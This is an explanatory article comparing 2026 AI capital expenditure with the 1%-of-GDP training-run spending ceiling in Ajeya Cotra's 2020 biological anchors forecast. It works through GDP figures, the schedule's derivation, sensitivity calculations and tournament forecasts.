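# AI capital expenditure as a share of GDP and the spending ceiling in the 2020 biological anchors model

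## What is being compared, and the figures needed to compare it

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that estimated when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Readers usually call the report "biological anchors" because Cotra used the human brain and its evolution to estimate how much computation such a system would need. She also assumed that spending on the largest single training run, the computation that turns data into a finished AI model, would grow quickly and then level off at 1% of the gross domestic product (GDP) of the world's largest economy.

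Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720–740 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, much of it on data centres for AI. The total is more than 2% of US GDP, and some readers have concluded that the industry has already exceeded Cotra's spending limit.

The two percentages measure different things. Cotra's 1% is the cost of a single training run, which produces one model. The 2% is what four companies spend in a year on chips, servers, buildings and power equipment, which they will use for a great many computations over several years. Comparing the two figures shows very little until we know how much of the 2% goes into a single training run.

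### The 2020 model in outline

Cotra asked in which year an AI development project could obtain enough computation to train one transformative model, of which people would then run many copies, according to a 2022 visual summary of the draft by the research organisation Epoch AI. This is a narrower question than when transformative AI will arrive. Developers already built their best systems by training large neural networks, so this route was at least plausible. Cotra treated computation as the scarce input, which she could measure in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer.

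One half of the calculation is the requirement, the number of FLOP the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra took the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. Her median estimate is about 10^28 FLOP, after her adjustments, if training means the activity of one human brain from birth to age 32, and about 10^41 if it means all nervous activity since the first neurons evolved.

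Her other four anchors lie between these two. Three of them assume a neural network with roughly the processing power of a brain. They differ in how much experience the network needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse, and they centre on about 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP. The fourth sets the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) equal to the number of bytes in the human genome, and comes out near 10^33 FLOP. Cotra put 65% of her weight on the three network anchors together, 10% on evolution, 10% on the genome and 5% on the single lifetime. She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six estimates are much too low.

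The other half is what a project can afford, which is the number of dollars it will put into one run multiplied by the computation that a dollar buys. Better algorithms enter on the side of the requirement, since a model trained with the methods of 2035 should need fewer FLOP than the same model trained with those of 2020. The forecast date is the first year *t* in which

*S*(*t*) × *P*(*t*) ≥ *R* / *A*(*t*)

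Here *S* is the money spent on one training run, *P* is the FLOP per dollar, *R* is the FLOP required with 2020 algorithms, and *A* is the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020. Because *R* is a probability distribution, the result is a probability for each year rather than a single date.

Epoch AI lists the rates that Cotra assumed. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. Algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, up to a cap that varies with the anchor. Spending doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches the 1% ceiling, which Cotra based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

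Over ten years at these rates, spending grows 32-fold, computation per dollar grows 16-fold, and algorithms, at the middle of Cotra's range, improve 16-fold. Together, these increase the effective compute (computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) available to a project about 8,000-fold. That is thirteen doublings, five of which come from spending. Once spending reaches the ceiling, it can grow only as fast as the economy, but the other two factors keep improving until they reach their own caps, so the model's progress towards the requirement slows without stopping.

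Holden Karnofsky makes the same argument in dollars in *Forecasting transformative AI*, his summary of the draft for lay readers. In 2021, when he was writing, training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest human tasks would have cost something like a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Better hardware and software lower that cost each year, while a growing economy, with AI as a growing part of it, raises what AI labs can spend on training, eventually to $1 trillion and beyond. The forecast date is when the cost falls to what labs can spend. Under a ceiling of 1% of GDP, a $1 trillion run needs an economy of $100 trillion, about three times the size of the American one in 2026.

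In the median case, the lines cross in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. According to Epoch AI, the model gives transformative AI a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Karnofsky gives roughly 50% by 2055, which looks like a coarser reading of the same curve. Cotra thought the curve was too high for the early years, when obstacles such as regulation could get in the way, and too low for the later ones, when researchers would probably have found approaches other than scaling up the algorithms of 2020.

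The spending ceiling is entirely part of *S*, the dollar term, so one can test it against accounts and price estimates without taking a view on how many FLOP it takes to match a brain. The test also doesn't depend on two disputable assumptions, that the brain is a good guide to what a machine needs and that computation is the main thing holding AI back.

### From one training run to a whole industry

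The dollar term refers to a *final training run*, the single computation that produces the finished model. Its cost excludes earlier experiments, the salaries of the people who designed it, and the cost of running the model for customers afterwards. The *all-in project cost* adds the experiments, staff and other work needed to reach the final run. Karnofsky also says that training takes researchers and experiments as well as computing power, though he raises this as a reason the forecast might be too early. These sums are hard to compare when people quote what a model cost without saying which figure they mean, as they often do.

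*Capital expenditure*, or capex, is what a company spends in a given period on long-lasting assets, such as chips, servers, buildings and power equipment. The *hyperscalers*, which run very large data centres, have the largest AI-related capex. The term here means Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, and includes Oracle and SpaceX/xAI only where stated. An *AI lab* is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains frontier models, often on computers it rents from another company. The owner records capex when it buys the machines and the lab records a running cost when it rents them, so adding the two counts the same machines twice. Some companies, including Alphabet and Meta, own data centres and also train their own models.

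An invented example shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose a hyperscaler has capex of $100 billion in one year. It spends $90 billion on data centres that serve cloud customers and run its search engine and existing AI models. It spends the other $10 billion on a cluster for its AI researchers, which is a large group of chips wired together so that they can work on one problem. The cluster will last five years, so a year's use of it costs $2 billion, leaving electricity aside.

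The researchers now train a new model. The final training run uses the whole cluster for six months and costs $1 billion, or 1% of the company's capex for the year. The researchers spend the other six months on experiments, which cost another $1 billion in cluster time, and the company pays them $500 million. The all-in cost of the project is $2.5 billion.

In an economy of $32.5 trillion, roughly that of the United States in 2026, the company's capex is 0.3% of GDP, the project is 0.008% and the final training run is 0.003%. Four such companies would have combined capex of $400 billion, or 1.2% of GDP. That exceeds Cotra's 1%, but the ceiling applies to the cost of a single training run. The most expensive run would still cost $1 billion, and it would have to cost 325 times as much to reach the ceiling. Even counting the full price of the cluster, since nobody can do the run without buying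 the cluster first, the run would cost $10 billion, about 3% of the ceiling.

The proportions in the example are made up, and real ones could be less lopsided. If a company used most of its new equipment for a single run, its capex would be much closer to the cost of that run. A run can also use machines bought in earlier years, so one year's capex is not a strict upper bound. Estimating how much of the industry's spending goes into the largest run requires evidence about runs and clusters as well as company totals.

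### What 1% of GDP amounts to

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) defines GDP as the market value of the goods and services produced by labour and property located in the United States, according to *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* in FRED, the online database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Companies report capex in the dollars of the year they spend them, so capex should be compared with nominal GDP, which values output at the prices of its own year. Real GDP is adjusted for inflation, so dividing capex by it would mix current dollars with inflation-adjusted ones.

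| Year | US GDP ($ trillion) | 1% of US GDP ($ billion) | World GDP ($ trillion) | 1% of world GDP ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 21.38 | 214 | – | – |
| 2023 | 27.83 | 278 | 105.7 | 1,057 |
| 2024 | 29.38 | 294 | 110.1 | 1,101 |
| 2025 | 30.86 | 309 | about 117 (interpolated) | about 1,170 |
| 2026 | 32.5 (first three quarters) | 325 | 123.6 (projection) | 1,236 |

The American column shows the average of the quarterly values in Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a commercial copy of the official series. Averaging is correct because BEA states each quarter at an annual rate, meaning what a full year's output would be at that quarter's pace.

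Articles from before the autumn of 2026 use slightly different GDP figures. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced planned revisions to every quarter from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026, beginning with the agency's release of 30 September. FRED's figure for 2025 was $30.76 trillion in June 2026 and $30.86 trillion after the revision. This changes 1% of GDP by about $1 billion, too little to affect any argument about the ceiling. The 2020 figure is outside the revised period and agrees with the $21.375 trillion in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, an annual series from BEA's accounts by state.

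The year 2026 is incomplete, but nominal GDP averaged $32.49 trillion over the first three quarters, using BEA's first estimate for the third. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), released on 25 November, raised the third quarter's nominal growth from an annual rate of 5.6% to 6.2%. That works out to about $46 billion more in the quarter's annualised level and leaves the average at $32.5 trillion. If the fourth quarter grows at a similar pace, full-year GDP will be closer to $32.8 trillion, and 1% of it about $328 billion.

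The world column is rougher and is useful only for scale. Its values for 2023, 2024 and 2026 come from two editions of the *World Economic Outlook*, the twice-yearly survey of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The 2023 and 2024 values are taken from Statistics Times' *world gdp* (2024), which reproduces IMF data from late 2024, when the 2024 figure was still a projection. The 2026 value is from Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, a graphic based on the October 2025 edition. The 2025 value is interpolated between the 2024 and 2026 values. The IMF forecast for US GDP in 2026 in Voronoi's graphic, a little over $31.8 trillion, is about 2% below the average of the first three quarters, which gives some idea of the likely error.

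All these values convert foreign output into dollars at market exchange rates. The United States is the largest economy at those rates, so Cotra's ceiling is a share of US GDP. Economists can also value every country's output at a common set of prices, a method called purchasing power parity. Statistics Times gives a world total for 2024 that is 77% larger by this method, which is one reason people dispute which denominator to use.

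Based on the GDP figures in the table, the four companies' planned capex for 2026 is 2.2–2.3% of US GDP and about 0.6% of world GDP. The ceiling for one final training run, 1% of US GDP, is about $325 billion. It was $214 billion in 2020, when Cotra wrote, and has risen by half in current dollars because the economy has grown, partly through inflation.

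## The 2020 model's spending schedule and how its ceiling was derived

Cotra expected training runs to stay well below the ceiling throughout the 2020s. In her spending schedule, the most expensive run of 2025 costs $1 billion, about 1/250 of that year's ceiling, and spending reaches the ceiling only in the early 2040s. She extrapolated recent growth to project spending through 2025, used the finances of large technology companies for the years up to 2040, and used the cost of past government megaprojects to estimate the level at which spending stops growing faster than the economy.

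When Cotra posted the draft in September 2020, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her estimates were "very much in flux" and that she had not pinned down many of the inputs.

### The first billion

The most expensive training run behind a published system in 2020 was for AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that plays the video game StarCraft. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series of posts from a Stanford research programme, puts its cost at roughly $1 million. Cotra guessed that the largest unpublished run, perhaps for a language model inside a product such as Google Translate, had used two to eight times as much computation and cost $2–8 million. Rose Hadshar quotes this passage and many others from Cotra's draft in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, an article she wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute to compare Cotra's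 inputs with predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament, the XPT.

To grow from $1 million to $1 billion in the five years to 2025, spending had to double about every six months. Starting from $8 million, it had to double only about every eight and a half months. Cotra thought a six-month doubling time was consistent with the recent pace of growth, based on a 2018 OpenAI analysis, and with the resources of a company like Google. She also thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. After that, spending would have to double about every ten months to reach $1 billion in 2025.

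She argued that deep learning had created enough excitement for several companies to budget a few hundred million dollars for a training run, even if it produced only promising research or a modest commercial benefit. That is somewhat less than $1 billion, and in a more conservative version of the forecast she put the 2025 run at $300 million.

### From $1 billion to $100 billion

Cotra could not extrapolate for long, because a doubling every six months would raise the cost of a training run from $1 billion in 2025 to the equivalent of annual US GDP before 2033. For the years after 2025, she therefore asked how much a company would be willing and able to pay if it had already spent $1 billion on a run and saw a chance of training a transformative model.

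At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Amazon and Facebook each had more than $50 billion. A few leaders of such a company could commit tens of billions of dollars fairly quickly. Large technology companies also had market values of about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought one of them might be able to borrow 10–50% of that value to train a transformative model, adding $100–500 billion. If AI kept improving, these companies would become a larger part of the economy and could raise more money. She concluded that by about 2040 a single company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a project.

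This figure covers the whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, which Cotra estimated would bring the total to two to ten times the cost of the final training run. For example, a company that put in $100 billion of its own cash and borrowed $400 billion could pay for a $500 billion project with a $100 billion final run. Cotra settled on $100 billion for the final run in 2040.

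Cotra calculated the doubling time from that estimate. A hundredfold increase in fifteen years means one doubling every 2.26 years, which she gave as "about two years". Epoch AI's summary uses two years, and so does Scott Alexander in *Biological Anchors* (2022), a long review of the draft. Hadshar lists 2.5 years as the input to Cotra's model but also reports the two years from her text, and doesn't explain the difference. The exact figure is about midway between the two, so rounding in opposite directions would explain it. A doubling time of exactly two years gives a $181 billion run by 2040, compared with $64 billion for 2.5 years.

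### From megaprojects to 1% of GDP

Cotra assumed that the largest economy would grow by 3% a year after inflation, close to the American average of recent decades, and that the ceiling would grow with it. She based the level of the ceiling on two US government projects. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, or an average of 0.34% a year. The Apollo programme, which put astronauts on the Moon, cost about 3.6% of one year's GDP over its four peak years, or an average of 0.9% a year. *Transformative AI and Compute* gives one rounded figure for such projects, 0.5% of GDP a year for four years, so the historical shares are uncertain.

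The Manhattan Project and Apollo look much larger when measured as a share of GDP than when their costs are only adjusted for inflation. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) puts the Manhattan Project at roughly $36 billion in today's money and Apollo at $250–300 billion, and AI spending has overtaken both. But the economy is many times larger than it was in 1945 or 1969, so the same sum is a much smaller share of it. At the GDP shares Cotra gives, matching the Manhattan Project in 2026 would cost about $550 billion, and matching Apollo's peak years would cost about $1.2 trillion.

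Cotra then raised the megaproject figure because she expected AI to be worth more than either project, both economically and strategically. *Transformative AI and Compute* reports that she allowed for spending of up to 1% of GDP a year for up to five years, for a total of up to 5% of one year's GDP. The ceiling for the final training run is 1% of one year's GDP if the run takes a fifth of that total, which is within Cotra's range of a tenth to a half.

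Other choices within the same range of evidence give quite different ceilings:

| Size of the whole project | Total cost (% of one year's GDP) | Final run, if half of total | Final run, if a fifth | Final run, if a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1.7 | 0.85% | 0.34% | 0.17% |
| Apollo, four peak years | 3.6 | 1.8% | 0.72% | 0.36% |
| 1% of GDP a year for five years | 5.0 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

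The figures in the table range from 0.17% to 2.5% of GDP, or about $55 billion to $810 billion in the 2026 economy. Cotra's 1% is a round number in the upper part of that range, and a run costing 0.9% or 1.1% of GDP would have no special significance.

### The schedule year by year

Cotra stated her spending figures in 2020 dollars, so they must be adjusted for inflation before being compared with current prices. US GDP in current dollars rose by 52% between 2020 and the first three quarters of 2026. Six years of real growth at Cotra's 3% would be a rise of 19%, which implies that prices rose about 27% and that one 2020 dollar is worth about $1.27 in 2026. This probably overstates inflation a little, because output grew faster than 3% a year as the economy recovered from the pandemic. The error is only a few per cent, and the method has the advantage of keeping each year's training run at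 the same share of GDP as in the model.

With a doubling time of two years, the cost of the largest final training run in year *t* is

*S*(*t*) = $1 billion × 2^((*t* − 2025)/2)

and the ceiling is

*C*(*t*) = $214 billion × 1.03^(*t* − 2020)

both in 2020 dollars. The $214 billion is 1% of US GDP in 2020.

| Year | Final run (2020 $ billion) | Final run (2026 $ billion) | Ceiling (2020 $ billion) | Ceiling (2026 $ billion) | Run as share of ceiling |
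|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 248 | 316 | 0.4% |
| 2026 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 255 | 325 | 0.6% |
| 2030 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 287 | 366 | 2% |
| 2035 | 32 | 41 | 333 | 424 | 10% |
| 2040 | 181 | 230 | 386 | 492 | 47% |

The schedule puts the largest training run of 2026 at $1.8 billion in current prices, so spending is ahead of Cotra's forecast if the largest actual run costs more than that. A $5 billion run in 2026 would be about three years ahead of schedule but would still equal only 1.5% of the ceiling.

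If spending doubles every two years, it reaches the ceiling in the first half of 2042, at about $414 billion in 2020 dollars, or $527 billion in 2026 dollars. It reaches the ceiling in about 2045 if the doubling time is 2.26 years, and in 2047 if it is 2.5 years. If spending starts from the conservative figure of $300 million in 2025 and doubles every two years, it reaches the ceiling in 2046.

The date when spending reaches the ceiling depends only weakly on the ceiling's level. Spending grows so much faster than the economy that doubling the ceiling delays that date by only a little over two years. Across the range of ceilings in the megaproject table, from 0.17% to 2.5% of GDP, the date moves from about 2037 to 2045.

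Cotra's model has no sharp corner at that point, however. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes her spending path as a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off gradually. A simple curve of this kind is

Smoothed spending = *S* × *C* / (*S* + *C*)

Spending is almost equal to *S* while *S* is tiny compared with the ceiling *C*, and almost equal to *C* once *S* is far above it. In 2042, when *S* equals *C*, spending is exactly half the ceiling, so the largest run costs 0.5% of GDP. Spending reaches 90% of the ceiling in 2049 and 99% in about 2057, but never reaches 100%. In this version, the saturation date is better placed in the late 2040s or the 2050s, depending on how close to the ceiling spending must be to count as saturated.

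The smoothing has little effect in the earlier years, lowering spending on the training run by 2% in 2030 and 9% in 2035. It lowers the 2040 figure from $181 billion to $123 billion in 2020 dollars, closer to the $100 billion that Cotra had in mind. A logistic curve with a different bend would give somewhat different years, but no curve that starts at this two-year doubling time and never speeds up can reach the ceiling before 2042.

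### What the ceiling implies for a project and an industry

Under the reasoning behind the ceiling, one project could spend 1% of GDP every year for five years, or about $1.6 trillion in total at 2026 GDP. Cotra set no limit on the number of rival projects, and two of that size would together spend 2% of GDP a year. She also set no limit on what companies may spend on running finished models for customers.

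The four hyperscalers plan to spend an average of $180–185 billion each on capex in 2026, or about 0.56% of US GDP per company. Even if the average company put all of it into a single AI project, its spending that year would be below the limit implied by Cotra's megaproject reasoning.

A final run at the ceiling would need equipment worth far more than 1% of GDP. Cotra measured the cost of computation by the rental price of a chip, as Hadshar's quotations show, so the cost of a run covers only the time it uses the machines. In the invented example above, a six-month run on a $10 billion cluster with a life of five years costs $1 billion. At the same ratio, a run costing $325 billion would need a cluster worth $3.25 trillion, a tenth of US GDP. If the run lasted a full year, it would need a cluster worth $1.6 trillion, which happens to equal the budget of the whole five-year project.

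These figures are too high to the extent that rental prices also include electricity and the owner's profit. Even so, someone would have to own equipment worth several per cent of GDP before anyone could carry out such a run. Industry capex should therefore exceed 1% of GDP well before a training run reaches the ceiling.

### Government projects as a guide to private spending

Two projects are a weak basis for a general limit, and the US government paid for both. It could fund the atomic bomb and the Moon landings through taxes and borrowing, without needing to earn the money back. A company has to persuade its shareholders and lenders that a project will be profitable. Private spending could therefore be lower than the megaproject figure if investors are cautious, or higher if they expect enormous profits.

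An early reader of the draft raised part of this with Cotra. He noted that a very large company has no army or welfare state to fund, so it could devote a much larger share of its resources to AI than a government could, but it also has far fewer resources than a whole economy. He guessed that these two effects would roughly cancel out, leaving about 1% of GDP for a megaproject.

Cotra agreed that a more detailed estimate was possible. It would start with the wealth a transformative model would create and the share its developer could keep, then calculate how much a rational company of the expected size would invest. The reader doubted that spending would follow such a calculation, since rich owners might pay for AI out of curiosity or altruism. Cotra thought companies were more likely to underinvest than overinvest, because they might be unable to raise enough capital even for an extremely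 profitable project. Her reply implies that a shortage of finance could limit spending long before it reached 1% of GDP.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project fits a national programme better than it fits today's competing companies. Without pooled resources, an industry could spend many times the Manhattan Project's share of GDP while each developer's largest training run remained small. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* lists three features of an "AI Manhattan Project": the US government starts it, it combines the computing resources of private companies, and investment in computation reaches a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a programme of this kind its top recommendation.

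A government could also press chipmakers to sell at close to the cost of production, in which case 1% of GDP would buy considerably more computation than at market prices. In the 2020 model, this would raise the FLOP per dollar but not the spending ceiling.

### An upper bound or a likely outcome

Governments rarely spend as much on a single technical goal as they did on the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and most promising technologies never attract anything close to that. So 1% of GDP could be about the most anybody would spend on a training run and still be much too high as a forecast. Alexander found 1% "really high" and tried 0.1% instead, which is about $33 billion in 2026. With that ceiling and Cotra's other spending assumptions unchanged, spending in the simple schedule stops growing faster than the economy in 2035.

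Cotra described her 1% as a maximum, but her model also uses it as the amount a developer will pay once a transformative model comes within reach. A maximum is reasonable for estimating what is possible, but a median, with some probability on higher and lower values, would be more suitable for forecasting what a developer will pay.

In Cotra's defence, ordinary technologies are a poor comparison, because the schedule describes what a developer would spend to obtain transformative AI, a prospect she considered "an enormous incentive". If developers believed that such a system was one training run away, they would have better reasons to spend than the US government had for going to the Moon. The strength of this defence depends on whether they would believe it in time. Investors who doubted that the run would work might refuse to fund it even if it would have succeeded.

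Forecasters in the XPT suggested that total spending could grow enormously without producing one enormous run. According to Hadshar, some of them expected developers to build modular systems out of many smaller training runs. Others thought that by 2050 developers might improve the same model continuously for years, which would make it unclear what counts as a single run. Another argument was that if a run should not last longer than a few months, its cost depends on how many chips a developer can use at once.

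In an interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra said she modelled the cost of a single model because it gave her something concrete to estimate. Several specialised models might together transform the economy before anyone could afford to train one model to do so alone. In that case, we could not use a ceiling on the cost of one training run to work out how much developers could spend on the way to transformative AI.

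Some XPT forecasters argued instead that AI could raise the ceiling almost without limit. If AI systems made the economy grow much faster than 3% a year, 1% of GDP would grow with it, and AI companies might control a larger share of the economy. This would affect the model's forecast only if it happened before transformative AI arrived, so the argument depends on weaker systems already having a large economic effect.

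### American GDP or world GDP

The early reader also questioned the use of US GDP, because large technology companies sell all over the world and may come to depend more on the world economy than on the American one. In 2026 a ceiling of 1% of world GDP would be 3.8 times as high as a ceiling of 1% of US GDP. He acknowledged that the world might fragment instead, with American companies shut out of China, but thought the relevant economy could still be about four times as large as that of the United States.

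In the simple schedule, the world ceiling postpones the crossing by about four years, to 2046 or 2047. Valuing foreign output by purchasing power parity would add about two more years. Neither change affects the schedule for 2026, when the largest run costs less than 1% of the smallest of these ceilings.

Cotra replied that she had considered using world GDP, but each time wanted to lower the percentage. Although companies may be global, she expected people to coordinate less closely across the world than within a nation-sized group, and so to devote a smaller share of their combined resources to one project. She kept national GDP mainly because it offered more historical cases for comparison. On this view, replacing American GDP with world GDP would also mean lowering the 1%, because her evidence for that percentage came from projects that one country paid for.

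## Model runs: how much the ceiling moves the arrival date

The spending ceiling affects the model's forecast only for systems that a developer could not afford before spending levels off, in about 2042. The model's median date for transformative AI is later than that, 2052, so raising the ceiling from 1% to 10% of GDP would make the median earlier, but only by about three to five years.

### Growth before and after the ceiling

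The ceiling restricts only spending, one of three factors that make a large training run affordable. The other two are cheaper computation and better algorithms. Measured in doublings per year, their contributions can be added together. At Cotra's rates, spending contributes 0.5 doublings per year until 2042, while cheaper computation and better algorithms contribute 0.4 each at the middle of her range. After 2042, spending contributes only 0.04 doublings per year if the economy grows 3% a year.

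| Source of growth | Doublings per year before the ceiling | Doublings per year at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Cheaper computation | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Better algorithms | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Effective compute | 1.30 | 0.84 |

Effective compute therefore doubles about every nine months until 2042 and about every fourteen months afterwards, so growth slows by roughly a third. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every three years, effective compute doubles 1.23 times a year until 2042 and 0.78 times a year afterwards. If it doubles every two years, the rates are 1.40 and 0.94.

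A system that a developer can first afford in 2052 needs 30.7 doublings of effective compute from the 2025 level. Effective compute doubles 22.6 times between 2025 and the spring of 2042, then another 8.1 times over the next 9.6 years, at the slower rate.

Raising the ceiling to 10% of GDP brings the arrival date forward by 3.4 years, to 2048. Spending would reach that ceiling only in late 2049, so effective compute keeps growing at 1.3 doublings per year until it completes the 30.7 doublings. By then the run costs $3.6 trillion in 2020 dollars, about 7% of US GDP.

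For systems that need still more computation, the gain is a little larger but soon stops growing. Once spending has reached the ceiling in both cases, the higher ceiling buys ten times as much computation in any given year. That is 3.3 doublings, so at 0.84 doublings per year the lower-ceiling case reaches the same level 3.9 years later, or 4.3 years later with the slower rate of algorithmic progress. Even a ceiling of 100% of GDP could gain no more than eight years at the middle rate.

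### A higher ceiling compared with a higher starting point

Suppose instead that the ceiling stays at 1% but the largest run of 2025 costs $10 billion rather than $1 billion. At first, the extra factor of ten makes every date about two and a half years earlier, because 3.3 doublings take that long at the faster rate. But spending then reaches the ceiling in 2035, compared with 2042 in the original schedule, and from 2042 on the two schedules are identical.

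| Year first affordable in the original schedule | Doublings needed since 2025 | Years gained from a 10% ceiling | Years gained from a $10 billion start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 6.5 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 2035 | 13.0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 2040 | 19.5 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 2045 | 24.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2052 | 30.7 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 2060 | 37.4 | 3.9 | 0 |

Spending that runs ahead of Cotra's schedule in the 2020s therefore brings forward only the cheaper systems, and does not change the 2052 date unless it also exceeds the ceiling. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimated that the cost of training runs roughly tripled each year between 2009 and mid-2022 (0.49 orders of magnitude a year). At that rate, spending would grow from $1 billion in 2025 to 1% of GDP in about 2030, and systems that the original schedule makes affordable in the late 2030s would arrive years earlier.

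The share of the forecast on each side of 2042 depends on the compute requirement. Cotra assumed in 2020 that a dollar would buy about 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, so a $1 billion run would provide 4 × 10^26. After 22.6 doublings, the largest run of 2042 would be worth about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Three of the six anchors centre below that figure: the single lifetime, the genome and the neural network that needs the least experience. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra gave these three a combined weight of 30%. The other three centre above it and have a combined weight of 60%. Each anchor covers a wide range, so the division is approximate, but the ceiling affects the larger part of the forecast.

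The spending ceiling could not have made the forecast wrong by decades. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blogger's retrospective from 2026, argues that most of the model's disputed assumptions have held up well but that its conclusion was about twenty years too late. Removing the ceiling would give the same date in 2048 as a ceiling of 10% of GDP, because spending would not have reached 10% by then. Moving the median into the early 2030s would require changing the compute requirement or assuming faster improvement in hardware or algorithms.

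### Limits and curves left out of the simple version

In the calculation above, spending hits the ceiling abruptly, while Cotra's curve approaches it gradually. With the smoothed formula from the previous section, the ceiling has a slight effect well before 2042. Raising it tenfold brings a 2035 date forward by about a month, a 2042 date by eight months and a 2052 date by 2.7 years. The gain still approaches 3.9 years for later dates. The tenfold higher starting point also brings dates after 2042 forward a little, but a 2052 date moves by less than a month.

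A higher ceiling also matters less if spending grows more slowly. With the 2.5-year doubling time that Hadshar lists, spending doesn't reach 1% of GDP until 2047. The higher ceiling then has less time to take effect, and it brings the 2052 arrival date forward by 1.4 years.

Cotra's caps on algorithmic progress, which the simple version leaves out, work in the opposite direction. In a test run, algorithms improve a hundredfold after 2025 and then stop, reaching that limit in 2041 at the middle rate. After that, effective compute grows by only 0.44 doublings per year once spending reaches the ceiling. With the requirement adjusted to keep the original date at 2052, a 10% ceiling brings arrival forward by 4.9 years, and the largest possible gain rises to 7.5 years.

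The maximum of about four years holds only while algorithms and hardware both keep improving. Extra spending moves the arrival date most when nothing else is improving. The price of computation does not reach Cotra's floor until the 2070s. If that floor and the limit on algorithms both applied, only economic growth could make up a factor of ten, which would take 78 years at 3% a year.

### Spending and the requirement in Cotra's range of medians

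Cotra thought the median could plausibly fall anywhere from about 2040, on aggressive assumptions, to about 2080, on conservative ones. In the simple calculation, a ceiling of 0.1% of GDP moves the 2052 date to 2056, and a ceiling of 10% moves it to 2048. With the hundredfold limit on algorithms, the dates are 2059 and 2047. A hundredfold disagreement about the ceiling could therefore account for roughly seven to twelve years of the forty-year range.

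The requirement can account for far more. Neighbouring neural-network anchors differ by a factor of about 300. Lowering the requirement by that factor moves the 2052 date to 2042, and raising it by the same factor moves the date to 2062. With the limit on algorithms, the range widens to 2039–2071, which covers most of the gap between Cotra's aggressive and conservative medians.

These anchors differ in how much experience the network needs, which Cotra called the effective horizon length. Epoch AI reports that she considered it the largest source of uncertainty in the model. Her values run from one second of experience to a billion seconds, or about thirty years.

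The published probabilities include this uncertainty about the requirement, but not uncertainty about spending. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) points out that Cotra used a single value for each of the spending, price and algorithm inputs, while her distribution for the requirement gives some weight to everything from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. The comment argues that this makes the final curve too narrow. Cotra did run a separate sensitivity analysis, and on its conservative assumptions the evolution anchor is still not close to affordable by the end of the century.

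The same critique considers it too optimistic to assume that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, and cites an estimate of about three and a half years for the preceding decade. In the simple version, using the slower rate alone moves the date from 2052 to 2056, the same delay as cutting the ceiling to a tenth. A reader replied that specialised AI chips might improve faster than chips in general, and that admitting more uncertainty should also raise the probability of early dates.

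Cotra's revision of her hardware figures shows how large errors in inputs other than the ceiling can be. Hadshar reports that by 2022 Cotra had raised her estimate of what a dollar would buy in 2025 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP, nearly ten times her original figure. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers had learned to use more of their chips' capacity. For a system that first becomes affordable in the distant future, a tenfold gain in FLOP per dollar brings the arrival date forward as much as a tenfold higher ceiling does. Unlike a higher ceiling, it also brings forward arrival dates before 2042.

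### The tournament forecasts as inputs

Forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) can be used to test the model with other people's numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting competitions) and 89 experts on existential risk and related subjects. Its many questions included three on chip prices, the cost of the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms. Only 31 or 32 of the superforecasters answered each of these three.

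Hadshar converted the median answers into inputs for Cotra's model:

| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 for 2025 (revised to 3.8 × 10^18 in 2022) | 7 × 10^17 for 2024 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
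| Time for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

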